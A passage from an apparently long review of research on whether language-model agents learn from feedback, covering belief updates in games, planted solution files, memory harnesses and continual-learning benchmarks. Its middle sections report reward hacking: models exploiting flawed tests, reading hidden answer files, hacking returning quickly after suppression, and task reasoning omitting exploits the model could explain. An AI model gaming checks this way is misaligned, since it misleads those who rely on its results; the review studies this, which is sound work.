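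The models probably lost some points for reasons unrelated to the opponent. In a randomly drawn table of payoffs for two actions, there is a 50% chance that one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that picks the other action has misused the stated payoffs, and knowing more about the opponent wouldn't help. The models also had to answer with a single letter, which tends to understate what they can work out. When the researchers put the decoded belief into the prompt, the models changed their choices a lot but didn't consistently earn more.

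The models' beliefs themselves became less responsive as the games went on. By round 10, the correlation between their belief updates and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's later updates were also too small.

Poker is a harder test because an opponent's bets are only indirect evidence about their cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's stated beliefs about an opponent's hand with two estimates, one based only on the cards and a Bayesian one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the card-only estimate, by 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance (95% interval 0.011 to 0.017). On the usual scale, this distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

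The difference of 0.014 is tiny compared with the model's overall error. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% where the reference gave 66%, and that gap alone corresponds to a distance of about 0.4. The model seems to have been far from both estimates, so the small difference between them is weak evidence about whether it ignored its opponent.

The way the model's beliefs changed is better evidence. The changes were three to six times as large as the Bayesian ones and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with them. Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia", although the beliefs moved a great deal without following the evidence. The result covers one older model and relies on its stated beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues found more accurate information about an opponent's card in the same model's internal activity than in its stated guesses, so it may have learned more from the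 betting than its answers showed.

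## Do habits from training persist where they earn nothing?

Models played the same games with very different default strategies, and those differences must have come from training. Training can also leave a habit that persists whether or not it earns reward. Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent on records where `search` always works. One policy is to keep searching whatever happens, and another is to search first and try `list` if the search finds nothing. Both earn the same rewards because `search` never fails in training, so training doesn't favour the flexible policy. Even if `search` failed in 1% of the training tasks and `list` always worked in those, the flexible policy would earn only 0.01 more per task on average.

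The usual training method also rewards actions indiscriminately. In the basic update, which Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, build on, the weights change in proportion to

R(τ) × [ ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … ]

where R(τ) is the reward for the whole trajectory and each term in the brackets is the weight change that would make one of its actions more likely. Every action in a successful run gets the same push, including those that contributed nothing.

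Researchers have looked for habits from training by moving a frozen model to a new environment or by continuing to train a model under a new reward. Continued training could remove a habit even from a model that never responds to the outcomes in its context.

### Solutions left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested frozen agents by placing the complete solution to each task in the environment. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, the solution was in a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle emails, notes and payments in simulated apps, agents could get the solution by running an extra command, which the help text described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

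A run counted as seeing the solution if a command's output revealed it, and as using it if the agent issued a command that named it. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on terminal tasks, in that order. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Benchmark | Runs that saw the solution | Runs that used it | Use among runs that saw it |
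|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81% / 79% / 80% | 37% / 50% / 50% | 46% / 63% / 63% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 98% / 53% / 94% | 17% / 6% / 15% | 18% / 11% / 16% |
| AppWorld | 98% / 100% / 91% | 0.5% / 0.3% / 6% | 0.5% / 0.3% / 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. This is clearly true in AppWorld and SWE-bench, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used the solution in most of the runs where they saw it. The models were also inconsistent. Over ten attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of the tasks, so on most tasks nothing reliably prevented it from using the solution.

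Access to a file containing the solution raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only by 1.0 point on SWE-bench and 2.6 points in AppWorld. Failing to notice or open the file explains only part of the remaining failures. When the researchers wrote the solution into the agent's first thought on Terminal-Bench, the agent still succeeded in only 61.7% of runs, so it must often have failed to carry out the solution or drifted away from it.

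The experiment also didn't test whether a habit persists after it stops working. With gpt-oss-120b, the agents' usual approach still solved 40% to 46% of tasks, and nothing they read indicated that it was failing. The results show that agents often kept their plan after seeing a very useful observation, but they don't show that agents would ignore a bad outcome.

### What made agents use the solution

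On SWE-bench, giving agents a dedicated file editor in addition to a command line made them less likely to use solutions they had seen. With the editor, gpt-oss-120b's rate of using them fell from 18% to 9% in the SWE-agent harness and from 18% to 11% in Terminus, a simpler harness. A version of Command A fine-tuned on SWE-bench-style tasks had never used the editor in that training, but its rate also fell, from 12% to 6% in SWE-agent and from 23% to 20% in Terminus. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the editor triggers a habit from earlier training of editing without first examining the surroundings.

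With only the command line in SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 5.8% of the original tasks, compared with 45.9% in Terminus, but it was no more likely to use the solution. If agents with better tools use the solution less because they need it less, gpt-oss-120b should have used it much more in SWE-agent.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often with more reasoning, going from 18% of the runs where it saw the solution with low reasoning effort to 37% with medium and 46% with high. But in AppWorld, it never used the solution with low or medium effort, and used it in only 0.5% of runs with high effort.

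Instructions also increased use of the solution. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used it in 23% of all Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to start by exploring raised this to 29%, and an instruction to investigate every discovered file raised it to 37%. The Terminal-Bench results in the table already include the strongest of these instructions, so the agents were probably less responsive by default than the table suggests. The strongest instruction also raised success on the original tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%, which suggests that exploring helps even without a planted solution.

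The effects of fine-tuning are less clear. Engländer and colleagues argue that training on a narrow range of tasks makes agents less likely to investigate unexpected information. They compared three Command A models trained on AppWorld with three trained on a broader set of terminal tasks. In AppWorld, the narrowly trained models used the solution in 3.7% of runs and the broadly trained ones in 6.3%. Each broadly trained model used it more often than any narrowly trained model did.

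The other benchmarks don't show the same pattern. On Terminal-Bench, the AppWorld-trained models used the solution in fewer runs, 41% against 50%, but only because they saw it less often. Both kinds of model used it in about 63% of the runs where they saw it. On SWE-bench, a model trained on similar tasks used the solution in 23% of the runs where it saw it, compared with 16% for a model trained on terminal tasks. That comparison leaves out the original Command A model, so it can't show whether either kind of fine-tuning reduced use.

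Narrow training seemed to make repeated attempts more alike. In AppWorld with the solution available, the narrowly trained models succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% vs. 34.5%) but slightly less often within ten (65.8% vs. 69.0%). The ten-attempt difference is only about two of the 57 tasks.

Engländer and colleagues think the habit comes from the examples used in training. An expert's commands usually return what the expert was looking for, so a model that imitates them learns to fetch expected information and gets little practice with unexpected results. They tried three kinds of fine-tuning to correct this, one of which removed files mid-task and restored them later. None made agents use the solutions more. Training can still make agents less rigid in simpler settings. For example, fine-tuning on bandits made Gemma 2 models try more buttons.

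### Did the agents think it was cheating?

An agent might recognise a file called `solution.sh` as a leaked answer and decide not to open it, either to behave well or to do what the user wanted. We would then learn little from its choice about its ability to respond to what it sees.

For runs in which agents saw the solution but didn't use it, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 analyse the reasoning that followed. This analysis found no case in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 expressed suspicion of a trap, and at most 4.9% in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-bench, more than 96% of the reasoning never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, however, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without planning to use it in 45% of these runs.

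The classification had no category for cheating, so a model that rejected the solution as unfair might have ended up under "prefers own approach" or "mentions it but takes no action". Written reasoning can also leave out what a model recognises. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studied a model that learned to exploit flawed programming tests. In about a third of the cases where the model could explain an exploit when asked directly, its reasoning during the task didn't mention one.

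The variants of the experiment give better evidence. When Engländer and colleagues renamed the file `README.md`, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 37.1% for `solution.sh`. That name doesn't suggest a leaked answer, so concern about cheating can't explain why the agent usually left the file closed. On SWE-bench, a name that identified the file as the solution to the specific task and included an instruction to read it first also had little effect. Use was 7.0%, compared with 8.4% for a plain `SOLUTION.sh`.

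In another variant, the researchers interrupted the agent when it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant. They didn't mention the solution or say that using it was allowed, but the agent's use of it rose from 37% to 53%. When the prompt told the agent to find and run the file, use rose to 95%. This result fits both explanations, because the instruction both draws attention to the file and gives permission to use it.

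What the prompt permits does affect behaviour in some settings. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text games and a file system containing hidden answers and other shortcuts. They counted the use of any shortcut as reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. All five models hacked less when instructed to follow the rules, and less again when explicitly forbidden to hack, though the rate didn't fall to zero.

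One study therefore treats opening a planted answer as desirable curiosity, while the other treats much the same action as misconduct. An agent with no instructions about it can't know which applies. In a larger test by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened them in 1.8% of runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 56%. Some models may have declined to look, and others may never have searched the right folder.

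For the models that Engländer and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench, inattention seems the better explanation for most of the unopened files. The evidence is weaker for AppWorld, where the gap is largest, because they didn't test a less suspicious command name there. Telling the models that they may use any file or command, without pointing to the solution, would test more directly whether they overlook the solution or doubt that they are allowed to use it.

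### The same rooms in the same order

A study of household search appears to show a trained habit more directly. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an agent on expert searches for objects in simulated homes, then moved it to homes with similar layouts but different object locations. In 84.5% of its searches, the agent visited rooms in a sequence it had learned in training. This total combines 52.7% that seem to have failed and 31.8% that seem to have succeeded. If so, the agent found the object in about 38% of the searches that followed a learned sequence.

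Bae and colleagues conclude that the agent acts as it was trained to, without adapting to what it observes. However, an agent that learns well from its observations could repeat the same sequence. Suppose the agent believes from training that a mug is in the kitchen with probability 0.5, the living room with 0.3 and the bedroom with 0.2. After it finds the kitchen empty, Bayes' rule divides each remaining probability by 1 − 0.5, giving 0.6 for the living room and 0.4 for the bedroom. The living room is still more likely than the bedroom, so the agent should continue its usual tour. Moving the mug to the bedroom makes that tour less successful, but the agent can't know in advance that the mug has moved.

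The agent should change its route if what it sees suggests that the mug is more likely to be in a later room than in the next one. For example, plates and glasses in the bedroom might suggest that the mug is there too. The agent should also change its route if it searches the same home several times and keeps finding kitchen items in the bedroom. Placing such clues in some homes but not others would show whether the agent uses them.

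Even without this fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini searched in similar ways from home to home, and only 21% of its action sequences were distinct. Bae and colleagues propose adding a separate module that keeps a list of likely locations and updates it after each observation, which raised the share to 50%. The method also found objects more often for the same search effort, which matters because an agent that picked rooms at random would vary its searches too. Some of what looks like habit may therefore come from failing to organise observations, as the summaries that helped agents on symbol maps also suggest.

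### When a trained agent changes environment

Xi and colleagues measured how much training in one environment helps in others. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments: a web shop, a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They then froze each model and tested it in all five. The table shows changes in score, in percentage points, for the smaller model and then the larger one.

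| Trained in | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Web shop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +6.3 / +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 / +14.9 | +4.7 / +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 / +47.3 | −0.7 / +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 / +65.4 | +4.9 / +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 / +21.8 | +1.4 / −3.2 |

Across the five environments, the two models gained an average of 51 and 41 points where they trained, but only 3.3 and 3.4 points elsewhere. Most of what they learned was specific to one environment. That alone doesn't show a harmful habit, because knowing how to craft items doesn't help an agent shop. A harmful habit should make an agent do worse in a new environment than it did before training. Scores fell in this way in 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and new environment, and many of those drops were small.

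The largest drop was in the web shop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on that list, then failed to produce valid actions when the harness didn't provide one. But the same training almost doubled the smaller model's web-shop score, from 15.3 to 28.4, so it doesn't always make a model rely on the list. Adding a list of actions to the web shop would test the explanation. If it is correct, the larger model's score should recover.

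Xi and colleagues also describe an agent trained in ALFWorld that repeated nearly identical searches in SearchQA and kept getting the same results. An agent trained in SearchQA failed at first too, but refined its query and found the answer. This is only one case, but it suggests that the ability to respond to an unhelpful result may be specific to the environment in which an agent learned it.

Learned behaviour also survived later training in a different environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger web-shop agent further in TextCraft, its web-shop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3, even though the new training never rewarded shopping. The new training didn't discourage shopping either, so we can infer little from this result about what happens when a reward discourages a habit.

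### Changing the reward during training

Reward hacking provides such a test, because researchers can close the loophole that let a behaviour earn reward. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with incomplete tests that accepted some wrong programs. They called a program a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests but less than 0.1 on the full ones. Hacks made up a quarter of the model's programs by step 164 of training and 40% by about step 180. The researchers then copied the model and trained each copy under a different reward, without telling it about the change.

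| Reward after the switch | Hacking |
|---|---|
| Flawed tests with two of the three loopholes closed | Concentrated on the remaining loophole, at 49% to 61% after 60 steps |
| Full tests | Fell to 6% within 20 steps, then to 3% |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% |
| Full tests for 80 steps, then the original flawed tests | Rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps |

Hacking wasn't a fixed habit in this model, since it followed the reward closely when the weights could change. The result with random rewards is harder to explain. Hacking and honest work earned the same reward on average, so a habit of hacking could have continued without lowering the reward, but it almost disappeared. The random updates may have weakened many of the model's learned behaviours, including this one.

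Hacking returned quickly after the training on the full tests, which is the best evidence that something persisted. The model took 164 steps to reach a hacking rate of 25% the first time and only 22 the second. Beigi and colleagues argue that training on the full tests suppressed the behaviour but left the knowledge behind it intact. When they showed the model a fixed set of hacks, it could still explain in about 73% of cases that the program was wrong, that the flawed tests would accept it, and why. This share hardly changed while hacking fell from 40% to 3%.

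The remaining 3% of hacks might explain the fast return without any appeal to stored knowledge. A model that rarely hacks rarely gets a reward for it, so the behaviour grows very slowly at first. In the simplest version of the training update, where a single adjustable number sets the probability p of hacking, the change in p at each step is proportional to

p² (1 − p)²

If it takes 22 steps to go from 3% to 25% under this rule, it takes 164 steps to reach 25% from about 0.4%. The algorithm that Beigi and colleagues used also rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, which lowers the starting point for a 164-step climb to about 0.1%. So if fewer than one in 200 of the original model's programs were hacks, which seems plausible, the different starting points could account for the whole difference in speed. Comparing the model with one that hacks equally often but has never trained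 on the flawed tests would show whether anything else contributed.

### How far hacking carries over

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b in programming environments that rewarded hacking, then tested it on other tasks. On short programming problems with tests that contradicted the instructions, its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on larger software tasks with the same kind of contradiction, and on text tasks with a stated grading method that was easy to exploit. The model already hacked often on the text tasks, which left less room for an increase.

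This shows that hacking can carry over to new tasks, mostly similar ones. It doesn't show that hacking continues where it earns nothing, because on the impossible programming tasks only a hack can pass the tests. A better test would use ordinary tasks with the loopholes closed and count how often the model still tries the exploits.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. These versions still learned to hack in programming, but on the text tasks they hacked about half as often as the model without the rules. Continuing to reward them for following the rules in conversation during the hacking training didn't reduce hacking on the programming tasks. Like the hacking, the rule seems to have affected behaviour mostly in settings similar to those where training had rewarded it.

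### Does one hack lead to another?

The experiments with changing rewards used training that altered the model. Roth and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in frozen models that kept their record from one game to the next. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 runs of ten games of Wordle and could find the hidden word in a file. The models often played several games before they first read the file, then almost always read it again in later games. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but also take the repetition as a sign that the models were exploiting the file deliberately.

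Several explanations fit the pattern. The agent may have learned that reading the file wins games, which would be in-context learning from success. It may be copying a command that already appears in its record. The shortcut also takes less effort once the agent has found the file, even if it has no new reason to take it.

Part of the pattern may also come from differences between runs, as with the mixed instructions in the Prisoner's Dilemma games. If the agent happens to look through the folders in only some runs, one hack will predict the next even if the first has no effect on the second.

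Other results suggest that the models respond to their situation. In single games of Wordle and two puzzles, most models hacked more as the researchers made the games harder, which we wouldn't expect if hacking were a constant habit. But a model can have good reasons for its first hack and then repeat it by copying its earlier behaviour. The file had the right answer in all ten games, so a model would have kept reading it whether it was learning from feedback or copying itself.

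To tell a learner from a copier, an experimenter could let the agent win two games with the file and then fill the file with wrong words. A learner should stop relying on it after a few losses, while a copier would keep reading it and submitting the words it found. This is the same problem as the scheduling tools that silently stopped working, except that here the agent could always go back to playing the game properly. A reward intervention that marks the recorded games as won in one version and lost in the other would also show whether the models keep reading the file because it leads to wins.

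## Do agents improve with experience in unfamiliar environments?

In an unfamiliar environment, an agent can't simply repeat what worked in training. If it does better on its fifth attempt than on its first, it may have learned from the earlier attempts. The harness partly determines what the agent can learn, because it controls how much of those attempts goes into the model's context and in what form.

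### Four ways to store a failure

Suppose the invoice agent is looking for an invoice from a supplier called Hartmann. It searches three times with different wording and finds nothing. It uses its last command to list the archive and sees the invoice there, but it has no commands left to open it. The harness could store this failure in four forms.

| Form | What the next prompt contains |
|---|---|
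| Raw record | Three `search` commands with "no results", then the `list` command and the contents of the archive |
| Written reflection | "I kept rewording my search when I should have looked in the archive." |
| Extracted rule | "If a search finds nothing, list the archive." |
| Model of the environment | A short program in which `search` covers only current files and `list` shows everything in a folder |

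The raw record keeps all the evidence, but the agent has to work out the lesson again each time and may copy the failed commands. The reflection and the rule are shorter and easier to apply, but they can be wrong. For example, if the invoice was also in the current files and the agent had misspelled the name, the rule would send the agent to the archive for no reason. The harness can check the program's predictions. If a search ever returns an archived file, the program is wrong.

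Writing down a strategy can change an agent's behaviour even without experience. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by having models write one strategy from a game's rules and another from the rules plus five rounds of play. In Twenty Questions, the strategies based on experience raised the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 by 4% to 6%, while those based on the rules alone lowered them by 9% to 48%. But in a game of hidden roles, Claude won 10 of 32 games with the strategy based on the rules alone and only 5 with the one that added experience. That difference could easily be chance, but it shows why a gain from reflection doesn't prove that an agent learned from what happened.

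### Do agents use the lessons they store?

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents depend on the content of their stored experience. They used 13 models, nine environments and four harnesses. Most harnesses supplied both raw experience (records of successful attempts) and condensed experience (short lessons drawn from successes and failures).

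The researchers altered the raw records and the lessons separately. They emptied the records but kept the heading above them, shuffled the steps, or substituted records from unrelated tasks. They emptied the lessons, damaged parts of the text, or replaced the text with unrelated statements or strings of symbols. If performance fell, they concluded that the agent had relied on the original content.

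Changing the raw experience given to agents often had a large effect. In the simulated household ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of tasks with its experience intact and 47.8% when researchers replaced its curated examples with irrelevant ones, a drop of more than five standard errors with 134 tasks. When they replaced its condensed lessons with meaningless symbols, it still completed 77.6%. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast in larger and smaller models, and conclude that agents use raw experience but often disregard condensed experience.

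The first half of that conclusion doesn't show that agents learn from outcomes. All the raw records came from successful attempts, so an agent could benefit by copying them without considering why they succeeded. Altered records can also mislead an agent that copies. In the paper's example of an irrelevant record, the question is where someone's father was born, but the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that copied this record would do worse than one with no example.

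The household results offer some support for this explanation. Qwen3-235B's success fell by 6.8 points, only about 1.3 standard errors, when researchers emptied the records it had accumulated itself. Shuffling the steps of such records lowered GPT-5.2's success from 75.4% to 47.0%. The models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but a scrambled record may do more harm than a missing one. In Kwon and colleagues' programming tasks, by contrast, scrambled attempts were as useful as intact ones, perhaps because a model can repair a program more easily than a sequence of household actions.

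### Why the lessons had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons. The first is that many lessons were too vague to help. One told the agent to look up a person's exact name when search results were ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Removing such advice should make little difference even to an agent that reads it carefully. The damaged version of this lesson was also still easy to understand, because the researchers had replaced only two of its words with error markers. A lesson containing something the model couldn't guess, such as which of two identical doors is locked, would be a much better test.

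Their second reason is that models give more weight to the current attempt than to stored lessons. They estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3 models. The lessons had little influence in any layer, the raw records had more, and the text of the current attempt dominated the later layers. This measure shows which text the output is sensitive to, but not whether the model understood it.

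The third reason is that some tasks need no stored experience. On two sets of questions that require several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62% and 48% correctly with intact experience. With that experience altered in various ways, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second. Each set had only 100 questions. The models' existing knowledge was apparently enough for most of the questions they could answer.

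Agents do sometimes use stored lessons, though. Zhao and colleagues also examined web tasks that agents completed without lessons but failed with them. In one, the agent had to find the refund for a cancelled order. It had a stored lesson not to open an order if the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson and reported the total of the wrong order. Without the lesson, it opened the right order and found the correct amount, $365.42.

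Lessons that help on some tasks and mislead on others could leave the average success rate unchanged, even if the agent follows them often. Zhao and colleagues mostly report success rates, so they may have missed changes in behaviour whose effects cancelled out. Comparing the agent's actions on each task with and without the lesson would show how often this happens.

### A model of the environment that data can correct

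A program that predicts the environment lets the harness detect bad lessons. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called Pinductor, in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an environment whose full state the agent can't see. It specifies the possible starting states, how actions change the state, what the agent observes and what rewards it receives.

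Qwen 3.6 Plus reads a description of the task and ten recorded attempts, then writes this description as a program. The harness uses the program to simulate many possible hidden states. It moves each one forward with the recorded actions and compares the predicted observations with the real ones. After an action a and an observation o, the belief about the new state s′ becomes

Q′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) Q(s)

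where the sum runs over the previous states s, Q is the old belief, T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation. If a door is equally likely to be on the left or the right, for example, and the agent's view is nine times as likely with a door on the left, the belief moves from 50% to 90% for the left.

A program that assigns low probability to the real observations gets a low score. The harness sends the model the program, its score and specific errors, and the model writes a revised version. After several rounds, a planning algorithm uses one of the best programs to choose the agent's actions.

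The corrections seem to matter a great deal. In Lava, a grid world with deadly cells, a program generated with a single request to the model won 8% of episodes, while the full system won 83%. In a second grid world, which has four rooms, the figures were 5% and 80%. A language model that chose its moves directly from its record of observations and actions won almost no episodes of either task when it couldn't see the whole grid. The record may therefore be much more useful once the harness turns it into a program and searches for a plan, although the planner also accounts for some of the improvement.

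The full system also produces many drafts and uses the data to help choose among them. Six and colleagues sent the same request for a block-stacking program 50 times, and 36% of the replies were exactly right. If ten such requests were independent, at least one reply would be right about 99% of the time. The system could therefore improve by picking good drafts, even if the model learned nothing from the error reports. Comparing revised drafts with the same number of fresh ones would separate the effect of the error reports from that of choosing among more drafts.

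Data can only distinguish between programs that make different predictions about that data. On the block-stacking task, the ten recorded attempts didn't show what the gripper does at the edge of the row, and the agent's further attempts didn't reliably correct the model's guess. The system won 60% of episodes on this task, compared with 100% for a similar system that could see the hidden states during learning. Part of the gap came from the difficulty of inferring the current state, and the rest came from a prior that the available feedback didn't correct.

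The agent also had help with exploration, because the researchers hand-picked the ten attempts to cover informative parts of each task. Pinductor is therefore good evidence that feedback can correct a model's assumptions about an environment, but weaker evidence that an agent will find that feedback on its own.

### Playing the same game again

To measure learning over a whole session, He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, introduced J-TTL, short for Jericho Test-Time Learning. An agent plays the same text adventure repeatedly, with up to 110 steps per attempt, and the game returns to the same starting point each time. If R(e) is the score on attempt e, the result for a session of K attempts is

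AUC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(K)] / (K × R_max)

where R_max is the highest possible score. AUC stands for the area under the learning curve, so an agent that improves early gets a better result than one that reaches the same score only at the end. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with different kinds of stored experience.

| What the harness carries over | Average of six games | Detective | Zork 1 |
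|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Full transcripts | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Relevant excerpts from transcripts | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Running summary | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Reflection after each attempt | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| EvoTest | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

EvoTest uses a second model, OpenAI's o3, to review each attempt. It rewrites the agent's instructions, records which commands earned points, and adjusts settings such as the randomness of the agent's choices. A version of the UCB algorithm then selects the next set of instructions and settings based on the scores so far.

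The scores of the agent without stored experience stayed flat across attempts, while those of the learning methods generally rose. EvoTest must have improved quickly on Detective to average 0.94 over the session. If its first attempt scored close to the 0.21 of the agent without stored experience, nearly all its later attempts must have scored close to the maximum. On Zork 1, even EvoTest averaged only 0.14.

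Full transcripts barely helped here, although raw records were the more useful form in Zhao and colleagues' study. The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues stored successes, while most attempts at these games went badly. A long record of failure gives the agent little to copy and many bad commands to avoid, whereas a reflection can pick out the one mistake that mattered.

EvoTest's gains came from several parts of the harness. On Detective, its score fell from 0.94 to 0.52 without the rewritten instructions, to 0.68 without UCB and to 0.82 without the memory of useful commands. It also fell to 0.68 when a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, replaced o3 as the reviewer. The agent's model stayed the same throughout, so its ability to read a transcript can't explain these differences.

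Every attempt starts from the same point, so an agent can improve by replaying the commands that earned points. This still counts as the whole system learning from outcomes, because the agent needs feedback to find those commands. But the improvement doesn't show that the agent has learned anything it could use in another game. The games are also public, so o3 may have known parts of their solutions from training.

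### Related tasks instead of repeated ones

Replay is much less useful when the tasks in a sequence differ but have something in common. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) contains six such sequences, in which agents query an unfamiliar database, fix bugs, play poker, identify radio channels, forecast sales or predict the course of a disease. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent that remembers these details should need fewer queries for later questions.

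Some models do well on such tasks without any learning, so Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, with its earlier experience and without it. They define the normalised gain as

gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

An agent's gain is the share of the possible improvement in its score that it achieves with experience. For example, if an agent scores 0.6 without experience and 0.7 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, gained 25.4%. The table compares using the full history with using a notepad that the model writes and updates itself, and includes 95% intervals.

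| Model | Full history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that the full history works better than systems designed to manage memory. The results for Claude and GPT-5.4 support this, but Gemini did slightly better with the notepad. Another memory system, Mem0, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, the same as the full history. The researchers ran each system only once without experience, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

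The full history worked much better here than in the text adventures. Exact details matter in a database, and a summary can easily omit a column name needed for the next question. The 2026 models may also be better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at finding relevant information in a long record.

The learning curves for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that experience helped more in some environments than in others. In sales forecasting, the agent with experience pulled ahead of the one without it by the third of 12 tasks and stayed ahead. In radio monitoring, its lead grew steadily as it saw more channels. In the database task, experience mainly prevented complete failures, which were frequent without it. Experience helped little with bug fixing, poker or disease prediction.

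In radio monitoring, the agent mostly has to remember channels that have gone silent, and in the sales task, an agent with a memory can keep old data that the task discards. Poker requires the agent to infer how its opponent plays from bets and results, then adjust its strategy. Luck makes small improvements hard to see over 120 hands of poker, but the pattern across the three tasks suggests that current agents are better at retaining facts than at changing strategy in response to outcomes.

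When the database changes after question 20, some of the facts the agent has retained become wrong. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They also measured the gain on the first task after each change in a sequence, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no gain on these tasks, so most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

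### When the agent doesn't collect useful experience

*Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) presents BELA, a benchmark on which agents didn't improve between tasks. In each of ten episodes, an agent questions the same simulated customer, recommends a product from a different category and reads the customer's reaction. Someone who wants sustainable materials in one category will probably want them in the next, so the agent should need fewer questions and make better recommendations over time.

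Yang and colleagues measured regret as the difference between the customer's ratings of the best product and the recommended one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Over 40 runs, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat simple baselines, such as recommending the most popular product, but their regret didn't fall from one episode to the next. Within a conversation, however, GPT-5.4's recommendations improved as it asked more questions.

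To check that improvement was possible, the researchers ran each episode five times with GPT-5.4 and kept a run in which the model had asked revealing questions. They used that run as the history for the next episode and repeated the process ten times. Regret fell across the episodes, and the model asked fewer questions. Choosing good runs lowers regret in every episode, but that alone wouldn't make regret keep falling from one episode to the next. So GPT-5.4 could apparently learn from good runs, although it didn't reliably produce them on its own.

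This fits the bandit experiments, where models chose well from complete records but often failed to explore. The prompt's instruction to ask as few questions as the agent thought necessary may have made the problem worse. An agent that considers only the current recommendation has reason to ask about solar-powered lamps, but little reason to ask about the customer's general values, because the answer may help only in later episodes.

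*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a more recent benchmark with a broader set of tasks, reports modest gains. It contains 120 sequences of five connected professional assignments. Giving agents feedback on a failed submission and a chance to resubmit raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. Some of that gain may come from the second chance alone. The best system completed only 47.67% of the levels.

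### Games without instructions

Agents have improved much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The agent gets no explanation of the rules, controls or goal. It might press a key and see a square move, then discover several moves later that moving it to a certain place completes the level. Later levels build on these discoveries and add new elements.

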